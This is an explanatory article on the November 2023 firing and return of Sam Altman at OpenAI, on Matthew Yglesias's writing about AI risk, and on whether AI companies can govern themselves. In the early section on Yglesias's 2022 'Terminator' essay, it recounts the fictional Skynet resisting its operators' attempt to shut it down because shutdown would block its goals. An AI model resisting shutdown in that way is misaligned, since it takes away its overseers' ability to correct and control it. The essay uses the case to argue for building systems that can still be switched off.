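# Matthew Yglesias on the November 2023 OpenAI Board Crisis

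## The firing and return of Sam Altman, and what Yglesias had written about AI before

On Friday, November 17, 2023, the board of OpenAI, the San Francisco company behind ChatGPT, fired its chief executive, Sam Altman. The board belonged to a charity that OpenAI had kept in control of its business so that the company's stated purpose would come ahead of profit, and firing the chief executive was the strongest power the directors had. Nearly the whole staff threatened to leave, and Microsoft offered to hire them. By the following Tuesday night, less than five days after the firing, Altman had a deal to return.

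Matthew Yglesias is a policy columnist who writes the newsletter *Slow Boring*, mostly about American politics and government. He was interested in AI but was an outsider to the field, and by his own account had only skimmed *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's well-known book on the dangers of advanced AI.

### Yglesias on AI risk in 2022

In April 2022, a year and a half before the crisis, Yglesias laid out his view of the danger in *The case for Terminator analogies*, published on Slow Boring. The article was about the alignment problem, which he described as how to design a superintelligent machine without accidentally setting off a catastrophe. He wrote that many of the smartest people he had met considered this the most serious issue facing humanity, but hated being told that they were basically talking about *The Terminator*. Their reaction had always bothered him.

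Yglesias thought the comparison to the Terminator films was fair as long as people remembered the right part. For him that was the nuclear war started offscreen by Skynet, a computer system in charge of American defense, rather than the android with the shotgun. In the first film, Skynet has the job of dealing with threats and classes all of humanity as one. In the sequel, Skynet learns so quickly that its operators panic and try to shut it down, and it strikes back because it cannot reach its goals if they succeed. Yglesias took his practical lesson from the sequel. He concluded that people have to worry about the design of a dangerous system before they build it, because by the time they want to switch it off, they may not be able to.

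Yglesias made only modest claims about timing. He observed that computing had a record of very rapid progress and that AI seemed to be moving fast at the time. OpenAI had released the image generator DALL-E 2 the week before, and Google had released PaLM, a language model that impressed him although he couldn't think of a use for it. He also challenged a BBC article in which researchers dismissed fears of Skynet. He agreed that a program built to play Go will never declare war, and that the worry concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems with broad abilities. But the article also emphasized how badly machines control bodies, which Yglesias called a red herring because a computer doesn't need legs to launch a missile.

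The political half of the essay matters more for what came later. Sarah Connor, the heroine of the sequel, tries to prevent Skynet by destroying the research that leads to it. Yglesias thought this was naive. He argued that the American military would carry on because its rivals in Russia and China would, and that a law against AI research would just hand the work to China. A US ban on building AGI would be "unilateral disarmament". He thought the remaining option was to solve the technical problem and build powerful systems that are safe and can head off the dangerous ones.

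That is close to OpenAI's own reasoning, since the company hoped to make AGI go well mainly by building a safe version itself. Yglesias did not draw the connection. His essay mentions OpenAI only as the maker of DALL-E 2 and of GPT-3, the language model he asked, for fun, to review the film's treatment of AI risk. The actors he discussed were armies, governments and researchers, and he gave no opinion on who should control AI companies or whether a board could restrain one.

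### Who controlled OpenAI in 2023

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. According to Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem*, the founders settled on a nonprofit after considering a government project, which they thought politically hopeless, and an ordinary startup, which they rejected because they did not want a single profit-seeking company to own superintelligence. The nonprofit soon ran short of money. OpenAI (2019) announced a new structure, explaining that it would need billions of dollars for computing power and staff, and that no existing legal form let it raise that much while keeping its mission first.

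The solution had several layers. At the top stood OpenAI, Inc., the charity, which had no shareholders who could vote its directors out. TechRepublic's *How OpenAI's Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters* traces the chain below it. The charity wholly owned a management company, OpenAI GP LLC, and the management company controlled the for-profit side. A holding company pooled the interests of the charity, the employees and the investors, and this holding company owned most of OpenAI Global, LLC, the capped-profit subsidiary. Microsoft held a minority economic interest. (OpenAI replaced this arrangement in October 2025.)

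"Capped-profit" meant that investors and employees could earn a return up to a limit agreed in advance, with everything above it going to the charity. For the first round of investors, the limit was 100 times their investment. All investors and employees signed agreements accepting that the company's duty to its charter, the document setting out its mission, came before their financial stake. As Understanding AI's *Firing Sam Altman hasn't worked out for OpenAI's board* pointed out during the crisis, OpenAI warned investors on its website that they could lose everything and would be wise to see their money "in the spirit of a donation".

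Only a minority of the directors could hold a financial stake at any one time, and those who did could not vote on decisions where the investors' interests might conflict with the mission. On paper, the charity's board could therefore run the business in a way that ruined its investors.

In March 2019 that board had eight members, five of them from outside the company. By November 2023 departures had brought it down to six:

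- Sam Altman, chief executive
- Greg Brockman, president of the company and chairman of the board
- Ilya Sutskever, chief scientist
- Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora
- Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur
- Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology

The first three worked for OpenAI and the other three did not. Toner and McCauley had both worked in effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence to do the most good. Part of the movement gives priority to catastrophic risks from AI. Dismissing Altman took a majority of four votes, so the three outsiders needed one insider to join them, and Sutskever did.

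### From the firing to the agreement

At noon on November 17 Altman joined a video meeting with every director except Brockman, and Sutskever told him he was fired. Brockman gave this account on X that night, and O'Brien (2023), in *OpenAI's ex-chairman accuses board of going rogue in firing Altman*, reported it the next morning. OpenAI (2023) announced that the board had fired Altman because a review found he was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which hindered the directors in doing their job. The board named Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, as interim chief executive. It also removed Brockman as chairman and expected him to stay on as an employee, but he quit the same day.

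Over the weekend Altman's allies tried to reverse the decision. On Sunday he returned to OpenAI's headquarters for talks, but that night the directors refused to reinstate him and replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming service Twitch. Microsoft, which had pledged as much as $13 billion to OpenAI, responded almost at once. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman, "together with colleagues", would join Microsoft to lead a new research team. *A statement from Microsoft Chairman and CEO Satya Nadella* (2023) preserves the post.

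OpenAI staff circulated a letter to the board on Monday, November 20. InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter* quoted it at length. The signatories told the directors that they "did not have the competence to oversee OpenAI" and demanded that the board resign, reinstate Altman and Brockman, and appoint new independent directors. They warned that they might otherwise leave for Microsoft. Sutskever also signed, having written that morning that he deeply regretted his part in the firing.

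Counts of the signatures differ mainly because the number kept rising through the day. *OpenAI staff threaten to quit unless board resigns* (2023), a Reuters report in The Star, put it at about 500. By early evening, Jones (2023) reported more than 700 out of 770 in *Sharks are circling OpenAI on the hunt for AI talent*. The final figure for Monday, 747 out of 770, or 97 percent, comes from *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023), a Financial Times story in The Irish Times that relied on people with direct knowledge of the matter. Associated Press reporters, in a story carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023), obtained a copy of the letter with signatures amounting to a majority of the staff but could not confirm that all of them belonged to employees. Any plausible correction to the figure of 747 would still leave a majority.

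On Tuesday Microsoft extended its offer to all of OpenAI's staff. The Hill's *Microsoft offering to match compensation for OpenAI employees threatening to resign* quotes Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, promising them a role at their existing pay if they needed one. Late that evening in California (already Wednesday, November 22, on the East Coast), OpenAI announced an agreement in principle for Altman's return. *Sam Altman returns as OpenAI CEO* (Gordon, 2023) reported that the new board would consist of Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, as chair; Larry Summers, the former Treasury secretary; and D'Angelo, the only member remaining from the old board.

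OpenAI made the reinstatement official on November 29. In their messages to staff that day, published in *Sam Altman returns as CEO, OpenAI has a new initial board*, Altman and Taylor said that Microsoft would get a non-voting observer on the board and that a committee of directors would oversee an independent review of what had happened. Altman and Brockman got their jobs back but no seats on the new board. Altman wrote that the company had not lost a single employee.

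### Why the power to dismiss Altman failed

After Altman and Brockman were gone, the board had four members, and when Sutskever changed sides it still stood three to one against bringing Altman back. Investors were looking into legal action on Monday, but no court had ruled by the time of the agreement. D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner settled without losing a vote, while they still held every formal power the nonprofit's governing documents gave them.

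Those papers could not guarantee them the staff's support. An engineer who resigns alone in protest gives up a good deal and does the company little harm, but hundreds resigning together can leave little of it, and the letter let each of them see how many others were willing. Employees also had money at stake. OpenAI had attracted them with equity much like a startup's, and investors had recently valued the company at as much as $90 billion, so the firing presumably threatened many people's savings.

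Microsoft then removed most of the risk of leaving by offering the staff jobs under Altman and, from Tuesday, promising them the same pay. Nadella had said on the day of the firing that Microsoft's long-term agreement with OpenAI gave it "full access to everything we need" for its plans. If the staff had moved, they could have continued much the same work under Altman at a company that was not bound by OpenAI's charter, and the charity could not have stopped them.

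On that Monday, Understanding AI was already arguing that firing Altman would do little to slow dangerous AI and would mostly shift power to Microsoft and Google, which might care less about safety than OpenAI had under him. Yglesias had made the same argument in 2022 against a national ban on AI research, but about countries rather than companies.

Microsoft's funding gave it leverage over OpenAI well before the crisis. Its first billion dollars had come with no formal control, but a laboratory that trains ever larger models always needs another round of funding. A former employee described OpenAI to Platformer as "a money incinerator". Even if the directors had defied the staff's threat to quit and kept half the researchers, they would still have had to raise money from investors they had just enraged.

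The threat to resign may have been partly a bluff. The signatories wrote only that they "may choose to resign", and according to The Irish Times the board was at one point ready to find out how many meant it. Some may also have signed because everyone around them was signing. Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher at OpenAI, did not sign and spoke of pressure to do so, according to thezvi's *OpenAI #8*. He agreed that the board should go but objected that the letter did not ask for an independent replacement, which is hard to reconcile with the demand for independent directors that InformationWeek reported. Because the deal came first, nobody knows how many would have resigned. The risk was enough to persuade Sutskever, who testified in May 2026 that he had signed to try to keep OpenAI from being destroyed, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *In a trial pitting him against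 Elon Musk* (2026). He was testifying in a lawsuit that Musk, another OpenAI co-founder, had brought against the company.

The directors made all this worse by explaining so little. Beyond the phrase about candor, the public got only partial, conflicting explanations. Sutskever told a staff meeting that the removal was necessary to make sure AGI benefits humanity. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, then told employees that it came from a "breakdown in communication" and had nothing to do with malfeasance, finances or safety. After becoming interim chief executive, Shear also denied that any specific disagreement over safety was the reason. Platformer thought that these statements together nearly exonerated Altman, and that the board's silence had made him the hero of the story.

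The staff complained in their letter that they had never received any written evidence. But Sutskever had written a 52-page document for the board accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying", as The Star's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reported from the trial. Altman denied on the stand that he had tried to deceive the board, and how far the accusations were true is still in dispute. In November 2023, hardly anyone outside a small circle could assess them.

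Platformer doubted that a fuller explanation would have saved the decision, because Altman was too popular for the board to win even if it had made its case well. That is not obviously right about the ordinary staff, since people who keep asking for evidence might have been open to some. But Sutskever also testified that he and Murati had discussed removing Altman "for a long time". They both knew the complaints well and still signed the letter asking for Altman back.

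## What Yglesias said about the board, its safety-minded directors and effective altruism

Yglesias does not mention Altman's firing in the *Slow Boring* pieces from the following weeks that are available in full, and no statement by him about OpenAI's nonprofit board, Helen Toner or Tasha McCauley has been found. He may well have made one. Many *Slow Boring* posts are for paying subscribers only, and he also wrote columns for Bloomberg, appeared on podcasts and posted often on X.

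Yglesias was most likely to give an opinion in his mailbag, the column where he answers readers' questions. *Third anniversary mailbag* came out on November 17, 2023, the day of the firing, and he listed its subjects as the Maryland Senate race, the Duke of Honolulu and changing one's mind. In his *Mailbag* of December 1, he discussed electric cars, Angela Merkel and parenting, and mentioned AI in passing, predicting that it would improve multiplayer games. A week later, a reader asked whether he shared the concern that AGI could soon threaten humanity's existence, and what might reduce the danger. In *The Slow Boring Mailbag*, Yglesias (2023) replied, "I'm not going to let the machines find out what I think," added a link and went on to a question about Henry Kissinger. For *Last mailbag of 2023*, at the end of December, he listed Nazis, the film *Ferrari* and Claudine Gay, then the president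 of Harvard.

Yglesias came closest to discussing effective altruism in a fundraising appeal eleven days after the firing, though he did not name the movement. Slow Boring was collecting money for GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to very poor families. He wrote that he often recommended GiveWell, a charity evaluator with close ties to effective altruism, because he thought it did the best job of finding where donations do the most good. He also saw some merit in the criticism that charity is a power move by the rich, and he liked cash transfers partly because they are less paternalistic. The movement's work on poverty has little to do with AI, and many people who admire that work have no patience with its work on AI.

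His 2022 essay on the *Terminator* films doesn't settle the matter either, because it could support opposite verdicts. Yglesias argued there that people must worry about a dangerous machine before they build it, so he might have sympathized with directors who were prepared to act early. But he also called it naive to try to stop AI by destroying the research, and he might have thought that firing one executive was no better. Both readings are guesses, and neither shows how he thought the directors had handled the firing, which is a separate question from whether Altman deserved it.

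Judging the directors on either count requires knowing why they acted, and the evidence about that is much better now than in 2023.

### The complaint about candor

The board wrote in its November 17 announcement that Altman's departure followed a "deliberative review process". Michael Tsai, a software developer who collected early reports on his blog, thought it sounded as if there was "something really bad" (Tsai, 2023, *Archive for November 17, 2023*), which was a natural reading. After OpenAI's chief operating officer ruled out malfeasance, the public had an accusation of dishonesty with no examples.

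A better explanation was already circulating that weekend. According to *Give OpenAI's Board Some Time*, an article written before Microsoft offered Altman a job, some directors believed they couldn't oversee the company because they couldn't believe what Altman told them. Toner gave a similar explanation, and McCauley said even less. Toner attributed the decision to "the board's ability to effectively supervise the company", according to Gizmodo's *The Old OpenAI Board*.

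Toner gave examples in a May 2024 podcast interview. She said that for years Altman had withheld information from the board, misrepresented what was happening at the company and in some cases lied outright. By her account, the directors learned from Twitter that ChatGPT had been released, and Altman did not tell them that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, although he kept describing himself as a director with no financial interest in OpenAI. She also said he had repeatedly given them inaccurate information about the company's safety procedures.

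OpenAI's failure to warn the board about ChatGPT could have been carelessness, since the company released it as a research preview and did not expect it to become so famous. The complaint about safety procedures is more serious. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt from reporter Keach Hagey's book on OpenAI, describes an incident from the winter of 2022. Altman told the directors that a safety board OpenAI ran jointly with Microsoft had approved three changes to GPT-4, the company's next large model. Toner later learned that it had approved only one. A director can't make sure a company develops AI safely if the chief executive misreports which checks it has passed, even if she has no objection to the product itself.

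Sworn testimony from 2026 supports Toner on the main point. Sutskever, unlike the outside directors, worked with Altman every day, and his 52-page document for the board made much the same accusation. He is not a neutral witness, since he helped to fire Altman and then had to explain why he had changed sides. Altman also disputes the charge. Still, the board clearly did not make up the complaint about candor afterward to justify itself.

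### The dispute over Toner's paper

Relations between Altman and Toner broke down over an academic paper she published with two co-authors in October 2023 on how governments and companies signal their intentions on AI. They criticized OpenAI for adding to the hype around AI and compared the company unfavorably with a rival, Anthropic, which had held back its own chatbot. Altman understandably objected, since a director had publicly rated a competitor above the company she oversaw. Toner defended the paper but later apologized to the board for not anticipating how people might take it.

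Altman's response probably hurt him more than the paper hurt OpenAI. He approached other directors one at a time about replacing Toner. When they discussed this with each other, some felt he had misrepresented them as supporting her removal. A person familiar with the board's discussions told *The New Yorker* that Altman had been playing directors off against each other in this way for years.

In *OpenAI #12*, a later newsletter post about the crisis, Zvi Mowshowitz concluded that Altman had tried to force out a director he disliked by lying to directors about what their colleagues had said. Mowshowitz thought that this and other misconduct merited the firing. He worries a great deal about advanced AI, so he was likely to sympathize with Toner, but his account of what Altman did agrees with what *The New Yorker* heard.

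A single seat mattered so much because the board was evenly divided between employees and outsiders. Without Toner, the employees would have had a majority until someone filled her seat. Reid Hoffman, co-founder of LinkedIn, had left in March, and Platformer wrote that by the time of the firing the board had arguably tilted away from corporate interests.

The paper may also have been a pretext for removing Toner. According to Gwern (2023), in *November 2023 Gwern.net newsletter*, a digest of links by a pseudonymous writer on AI, OpenAI executives told Sutskever that the real aim was to give the company more "independence" from effective altruism. If so, people at the top of OpenAI were already trying to reduce the movement's influence before the board moved against Altman. Toner and McCauley would then have had reason to think they were about to lose whatever control they had, and that waiting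 was risky.

### What the WilmerHale review found

After Altman's return, the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate, and OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024. The lawyers concluded that the old board had acted within its broad discretion in dismissing Altman, but that his conduct did not mandate removal. They attributed the decision to a breakdown of trust between Altman and the directors, not to concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances.

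They were more critical of how the directors had acted. The board had moved on a shortened timetable and had not told important stakeholders in advance. It had not held a full inquiry or let Altman respond to its concerns. That is hard to reconcile with the "deliberative review process" described in the original announcement.

The finding that Altman's conduct did not mandate removal gives his supporters only weak support, because a board may replace a chief executive it no longer trusts without proving that it had no choice. The published summary also contains no finding that the directors were wrong to distrust him. Because OpenAI did not publish the evidence, outsiders couldn't check how the lawyers had weighed the individual complaints.

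Toner has defended the secrecy, saying the directors expected Altman to do everything he could to stop them as soon as he had any idea of their plan. That would explain why they did not warn him, but it is a weaker excuse for having so little ready to tell the staff after they fired him.

The directors may have thought they wouldn't need to say much. Two people familiar with their thinking told *Time* that senior leaders at OpenAI had brought complaints about Altman to the board, so the board expected their support. Shortly before the WilmerHale summary came out, *The New York Times* reported that Murati and Sutskever had both been major sources of information for the directors. Murati strongly denied this, as Mowshowitz noted at the time. Sutskever's later testimony suggests the report was right about him.

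The directors seem to have mistaken private complaints for a promise of public support. People who complain to the board about their boss have not agreed to defend the board when hundreds of colleagues threaten to quit. The directors misjudged OpenAI's managers, and a director could have made that mistake whatever she believed about AI.

### Whether effective altruism drove the firing

Some of the press blamed effective altruism before the crisis was over. On Monday, November 20, *OpenAI's crackup is another black eye for effective altruism* (Roberts, 2023) compared Altman's fall to that of Sam Bankman-Fried a year earlier. Bankman-Fried had founded the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX and was one of the movement's largest donors. By Wednesday, the Wall Street Journal's *Altman firing showed influence of effective altruism* (2023) had reported that the movement wanted AI development to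 slow down and that Altman's return had shown the limits of its power.

The accusation had some basis. OpenAI had claimed before the firing that none of its directors were effective altruists. The journalist Garrison Lovely doubted that the movement was to blame, but he dismissed OpenAI's claim in Obsolete's *Is Effective Altruism Really to Blame for the OpenAI Debacle?* because Toner and McCauley had deep ties to the movement. Reporting also pointed to a dispute about safety. Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel described in *The Atlantic* how people at OpenAI disagreed over whether to bring products to market quickly or proceed with caution. The programmer Simon Willison recommended their article on his blog that Monday, in *20th November 2023*, and thought it strongly supported the theory that these disagreements had led to the firing (Willison, 2023).

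Ezra Klein, the *New York Times* columnist who co-founded Vox with Yglesias, found that theory natural too and had trouble giving it up. He explained why on his podcast, in a conversation with the technology journalists Kevin Roose and Casey Newton that New Savanna's *The OpenAI Affair and the Nature of Business in an Era of Intelligent Machines* (2023) excerpts. Klein said that people on both sides had told him AI safety was not behind the dispute between Altman and the board. At first he did not believe them, because the subject seemed so fundamental to OpenAI, but in the end they convinced him. (This was Klein's conclusion, and his friendship with Yglesias is no reason to assume that Yglesias shared it.)

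The agreement between the two sides is good evidence because they had different interests. Altman's allies had reason to deny that he had been reckless about safety. The directors could have claimed to have risked everything to protect humanity, but they didn't. They did have a reason to be cautious, since the label "effective altruist" was by then a liability in Silicon Valley. But the WilmerHale lawyers reached the same conclusion about safety, and so did Emmett Shear, who had no part in the original decision.

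The vote is another problem for the theory, because only two of the four directors who dismissed Altman came from effective altruism. Sutskever cared intensely about the dangers of AGI, but his case against Altman was about honesty, and D'Angelo ran a technology company. One can include them by counting everyone who fears advanced AI as a sympathizer. Lovely criticized the news site Semafor for doing something similar, and asked whether Alan Turing and Stephen Hawking, who both worried about intelligent machines, should count as well.

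Another theory in those weeks was that a secret research advance called Q* had frightened the board. Mowshowitz wrote in *OpenAI: Altman Returns* that he did not believe Q* had played a substantive part.

Although all sides denied that the directors had fired Altman over a particular unsafe product or plan, nobody disputed that Toner and McCauley thought advanced AI could be extremely dangerous. That belief must have affected how they judged his conduct. A director who thinks her company may build the most dangerous technology in history will tolerate less evasion than the director of an ordinary software firm, and be more willing to risk the company's value. Effective altruism helps explain why the two women were on the board and why they took their duty to supervise Altman so seriously. It doesn't explain why D'Angelo and Sutskever voted with them, and there is little sign that the movement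 planned to slow down AI by removing Altman.

That distinction did little to improve the movement's reputation. The blogger Scott Alexander complained in his Astral Codex Ten post *In Continued Defense Of Effective Altruism* that the movement's critics contradicted each other about everything except two things it had supposedly done, endorsing Bankman-Fried and bungling a "corporate coup" at OpenAI. He responded by listing what effective altruists had accomplished.

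Newton was more concerned about who would now oversee the AI companies. He told Klein that he took people who warned of AI's dangers seriously and wanted them on company boards, and that he thought they had lost a great deal of ground in a couple of weeks. Klein pointed out that the directors who replaced Toner and McCauley did not share their views on safety. The new directors knew how to run companies, and Klein expected them to be very interested in whether OpenAI made money.

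## Whether AI companies can govern themselves

Self-governance means that an AI company controls itself through its own board, charter and policies, without legal compulsion. No comment by Yglesias on what the crisis meant for self-governance has turned up. Since 2024 he has made a broader case for public policy on AI in *Slow Boring*. None of those articles is about Altman's firing, and they shouldn't be read as a verdict on it. But he explains in them why he thinks government has work to do on AI, which bears on how much to expect from a board.

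OpenAI had tried an unusually strong form of self-governance, and better legal drafting would probably not have saved it. The investors had no governance rights, but the Bloomberg columnist Matt Levine, quoted in Fortune (2023) during the crisis, wrote that they had the money.

### Electricity and the dispute over superintelligence

In *What the AI debate is really about* (2024), Yglesias complained about sorting people into AI "doomers" and "optimists". He pointed out that a completely unregulated electricity industry would cause unacceptable pollution and death, yet nobody calls people who want utilities regulated "electricity doomers". He thought most people who worried about AI safety were similarly arguing that AI had enormous benefits and could doom humanity only if people plowed ahead heedlessly.

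The comparison suggests a reason to doubt that AI companies can govern themselves. Smoke from a coal plant harms many people who have no say in how the company is run, and cleaning it up costs the company money. Even conscientious managers will be tempted to do too little, especially if their competitors do nothing. A company that releases a dangerous AI system early is in much the same position, since it keeps the profit and shares the harm with everyone else. OpenAI's founders hoped to escape that pressure by putting a charity in charge, but the charity still depended on investors and staff who felt the same pressure.

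The comparison is less useful as a guide to what the rules should be. Regulators can measure the sulfur coming out of a chimney and have decades of evidence about what it does to people. They have no comparable way to measure how dangerous an AI model is, and experts disagree about whether the worst outcome is possible.

Yglesias thought this last disagreement was the real division in the debate. He argued that most of the people who mocked doomers were not especially optimistic about AI. Some thought it was a bubble about to burst, and others looked forward to it as Silicon Valley's next big product. He called them all "normalizers" because they had the same arguments about AI that they had already had about cryptocurrency and social media. Some worried about biased algorithms or monopoly and others thought the press was unfair to founders, but none of them believed in superintelligence.

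Applied to OpenAI, the division helps explain why people took such different lessons from the same five days. To a normalizer, a clumsy board had lost a fight with a popular chief executive, and the remedy was to find better directors. Someone who expected superintelligence could see the loss of one of the few brakes on a technology that might kill everyone. (Yglesias is not known to have applied the idea this way.)

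Whether someone is a normalizer or expects superintelligence does not reliably predict whether they want regulation, though. A normalizer who worries about monopoly may want strict rules, but not about extinction. Someone who expects superintelligence may oppose national limits for fear that China will build it first. Yglesias raised this objection to a ban in 2022.

By February 2026 Yglesias did not know which camp was right. The economist Brad DeLong, in *Reacting to Matt Yglesias's Confession*, summarized a post in which Yglesias said that AI might level off as one more important invention or might rapidly become superintelligent. Yglesias said he was having trouble writing columns because the two futures called for such different policies. DeLong, who did not share this uncertainty, regarded AI models as tools for getting at what humanity already knows. He replied that giving up does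 nothing for the problems of the next decade.

That is a fair complaint about a columnist, but Yglesias's uncertainty doesn't justify letting AI companies govern themselves. Just as people buy fire insurance without expecting a fire, a government can require safety tests without first deciding whether superintelligence is coming.

### Fire departments and building codes

Yglesias used the example of fire himself in May 2025, in Slow Boring's *Politicians need to take AI progress seriously*. He was responding to an interview in which Vice President JD Vance talked up the benefits of AI without engaging much with specific problems. Yglesias thought this was a failing in a politician, because "making policy is largely dealing with downsides". He argued that such problems can be solved, but that somebody has to solve them. He wrote that house fires no longer seem like a major national issue in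 America partly because people, mostly acting through government, created fire departments and wrote building safety codes.

Yglesias wrote mostly about jobs and taxes in the article and did not mention boards or charters. Vance had cited bank tellers, whose numbers grew after cash machines arrived, and Yglesias replied that the number of tellers peaked in 2007 and had since fallen by about half. He also warned that Social Security and Medicare, which depend on payroll taxes, could run short of money even in a richer country if AI reduced the share of income that goes to wages.

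A passage by Yglesias on self-driving cars bears on what he expects from companies. The cars could make traffic worse, because people will put up with longer trips if they don't have to drive. Yglesias thought an engineer or businessperson working on the cars could reasonably dismiss this concern by saying that easy solutions exist, such as charging drivers to use crowded roads. Politicians can't, because they have to deliver the solution. This suggests that a company builds the product and government deals with many of its effects on everyone else. But Yglesias was writing about traffic, and he might well ask more of a company whose product could cause a catastrophe.

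The building code comparison Yglesias made in an article about Vance also fits OpenAI's crisis well, though he had no reason to discuss that there. A building code applies to every builder in town, including the careless ones, but OpenAI's charter applied only to OpenAI, so the staff could get around it by accepting Microsoft's job offer. A safety law would have applied at Microsoft too, so the staff's move would have endangered safety less, even if it had still ruined the charity.

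Fire is a less comforting precedent for the most extreme risks. Cities learned to write good codes partly from fires, and they could rebuild afterward. Yglesias argued in his 2022 essay on the *Terminator* films that a superintelligent machine might not allow a second attempt. In 2025, he listed a slowdown, a "global doom scenario" and a normal economic transformation as possible futures, and made his case mainly about the third.

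He doesn't like regulation for its own sake either. In the same article he blamed regulatory constraints for the housing shortage and feared that parking laws would waste much of the benefit of self-driving cars. He also admitted that he had already favored his recommended policies for ten or fifteen years, and that they weren't creative enough for what might be coming.

### Yglesias in September 2026

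Yglesias came closer to discussing the control of AI companies in a September 2026 mailbag column, *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I.* A reader suggested that only an international agreement to slow down could prevent a race between companies and nations, but feared that a slowdown would burst the AI bubble and sink the economy. Yglesias answered the economic question but not the one about governance. He argued that the money and labor now going into data centers would otherwise be used elsewhere. He also found it politically bizarre that the Trump administration presented itself as the industry's greatest friend when it could have offered voters some reassurance about electricity prices.

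If he is right about the economy, that refutes one argument against regulation. It doesn't settle whether governments could agree on a slowdown or enforce one, which was the harder part of the reader's question.

Four days later he published *A simple plan to save the world from rogue A.I.* (2026), in response to the resignation of Jacob Coxon, a senior Anthropic employee. Coxon feared that a model capable of recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better and better AI, could lead to human extinction. His resignation became national news after a security breach at Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

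Yglesias did not think Coxon's resignation was significant at first, because he had known for years that the leading companies were full of people with similar fears. He came to think its effect on the public was important. Most people assume that anyone who really believed AI was dangerous would not be building it, so they see warnings from executives like Altman as marketing or an attempt to get favorable regulation. Coxon did what they would expect a frightened person to do. Yglesias was not sure that everyone with the same fears should resign too.

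To explain why most of them stay, he recalled that Altman, Musk and the other founders had made OpenAI a nonprofit because they feared Google's dominance. He added that safety-minded people had since turned against complete openness and now thought safety required private testing before release. This is the closest he comes to discussing OpenAI's structure. He explains the founders' motives but does not address whether a nonprofit could keep control once the technology became valuable, which is the question November 2023 raised.

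Yglesias also said that people who wanted to forestall any AI regulation were engaging in emotional manipulation, because they kept saying that those who had worried longest about AI were weird. He agreed that the people they were describing were eccentric, but said many founders of successful companies were too. He asked skeptics to argue about the risk itself.

Coxon's departure and the OpenAI staff letter together complicate the hope that employees will keep AI companies honest. Employees can draw attention to a danger by leaving, but in 2023 OpenAI's staff used the threat of leaving to defeat the directors whose job was to put the mission first.

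### What two Lawfare articles made of the crisis

In November 2023, the lawyers Eugenia Lostri, Alan Rozenshtein and Chinmayi Sharma argued in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, that the crisis had discredited self-regulation. Scientific American's opinion article *OpenAI's Soap Opera Collapse Bodes Ill for AI Benefiting Humanity* was harsher, calling the company "entirely beholden to ruthless capitalism" despite its nonprofit structure.

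The Lawfare article is more convincing here, although one failure is limited evidence about a whole class of institutions and a better-prepared board might have won. If the public is relying on a board to prevent a catastrophe, the arrangement has to survive some clumsiness, and this one lasted less than five days after the board fired Sam Altman.

In October 2024, Rozenshtein and Brett McDonnell took a more favorable view of unusual corporate forms. That view is compatible with his earlier one, because a company's structure may be too weak to protect the public by itself and still be worth having. For instance, it may give directors legal cover to turn down a profitable but reckless plan.

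Yglesias agrees with the first article that government must act, but for a different reason. Lostri and her colleagues reasoned from the failure of one company. His comparisons with electricity and fire would hold even if every AI company had an excellent board, because a well-run power company still pollutes if the law lets it. They are also compatible with the second article, since a city can have both a building code and conscientious builders. He has no known opinion on whether a charity, a trust or a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests) makes a better owner for an AI laboratory.

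### OpenAI, Anthropic and Washington since the crisis

Chicago Booth Review's *Capitalisn't* (2025) recounted that after the crisis, OpenAI's new board announced that the mission would need far more capital. The company then began changing its structure. It first planned to end the nonprofit's control, but dropped that plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states. In October 2025 the attorneys general let the business become a public benefit corporation, on conditions. The nonprofit appoints the company's directors and can remove them. On questions of safety and security those directors may consider only the mission, and a safety committee of the nonprofit can halt the release of a model. The old board's powers were at least as great on paper, but OpenAI made these commitments to public officials, so this is no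 longer pure self-governance. Nobody knows whether the committee could stop a release that staff and investors badly wanted.

Anthropic relies on a trust, whose members elect most of its board and may not directly hold its stock. According to Salvaggio's *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), the company was preparing in November 2026 to sell shares to the public and hoped for a valuation of $1.4 trillion. The new shareholders will have little power over the trust, because the co-founders kept a narrow majority of the vote on almost everything else, as Fortune reported from the October filing. That protects the trust from Wall Street better than from Anthropic's founders or staff, and at OpenAI the staff did the most to defeat the board. Anthropic also controls what outsiders see. It commissioned a report from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, on how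 much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Salvaggio notes that Anthropic redacted the evidence METR considered most useful, saying it might help competitors.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, no longer thinks voluntary measures are enough. The company at first supported laws in California, New York and Illinois that required developers to disclose their safety procedures and tests. Amodei has since written that the risks "are clearly here" and that it is time for binding regulation. His latest essay proposes a five-part legislative plan, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI #197*, and lists steps Anthropic has taken on its own.

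When an AI company asks for regulation, critics suspect it of wanting to burden its rivals. David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on technology, said Amodei wanted "a DMV for AI". Fortune (2026) ran a headline saying that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation, which is close to Yglesias's point about electricity. Amodei replied to such critics that it all depends on what the regulation contains, and that Anthropic tries hard to propose rules that would slow down the leading companies. He is right that the content matters more than the motive, because a rule that only the richest laboratories could afford to follow would protect them whatever its sponsors intended.

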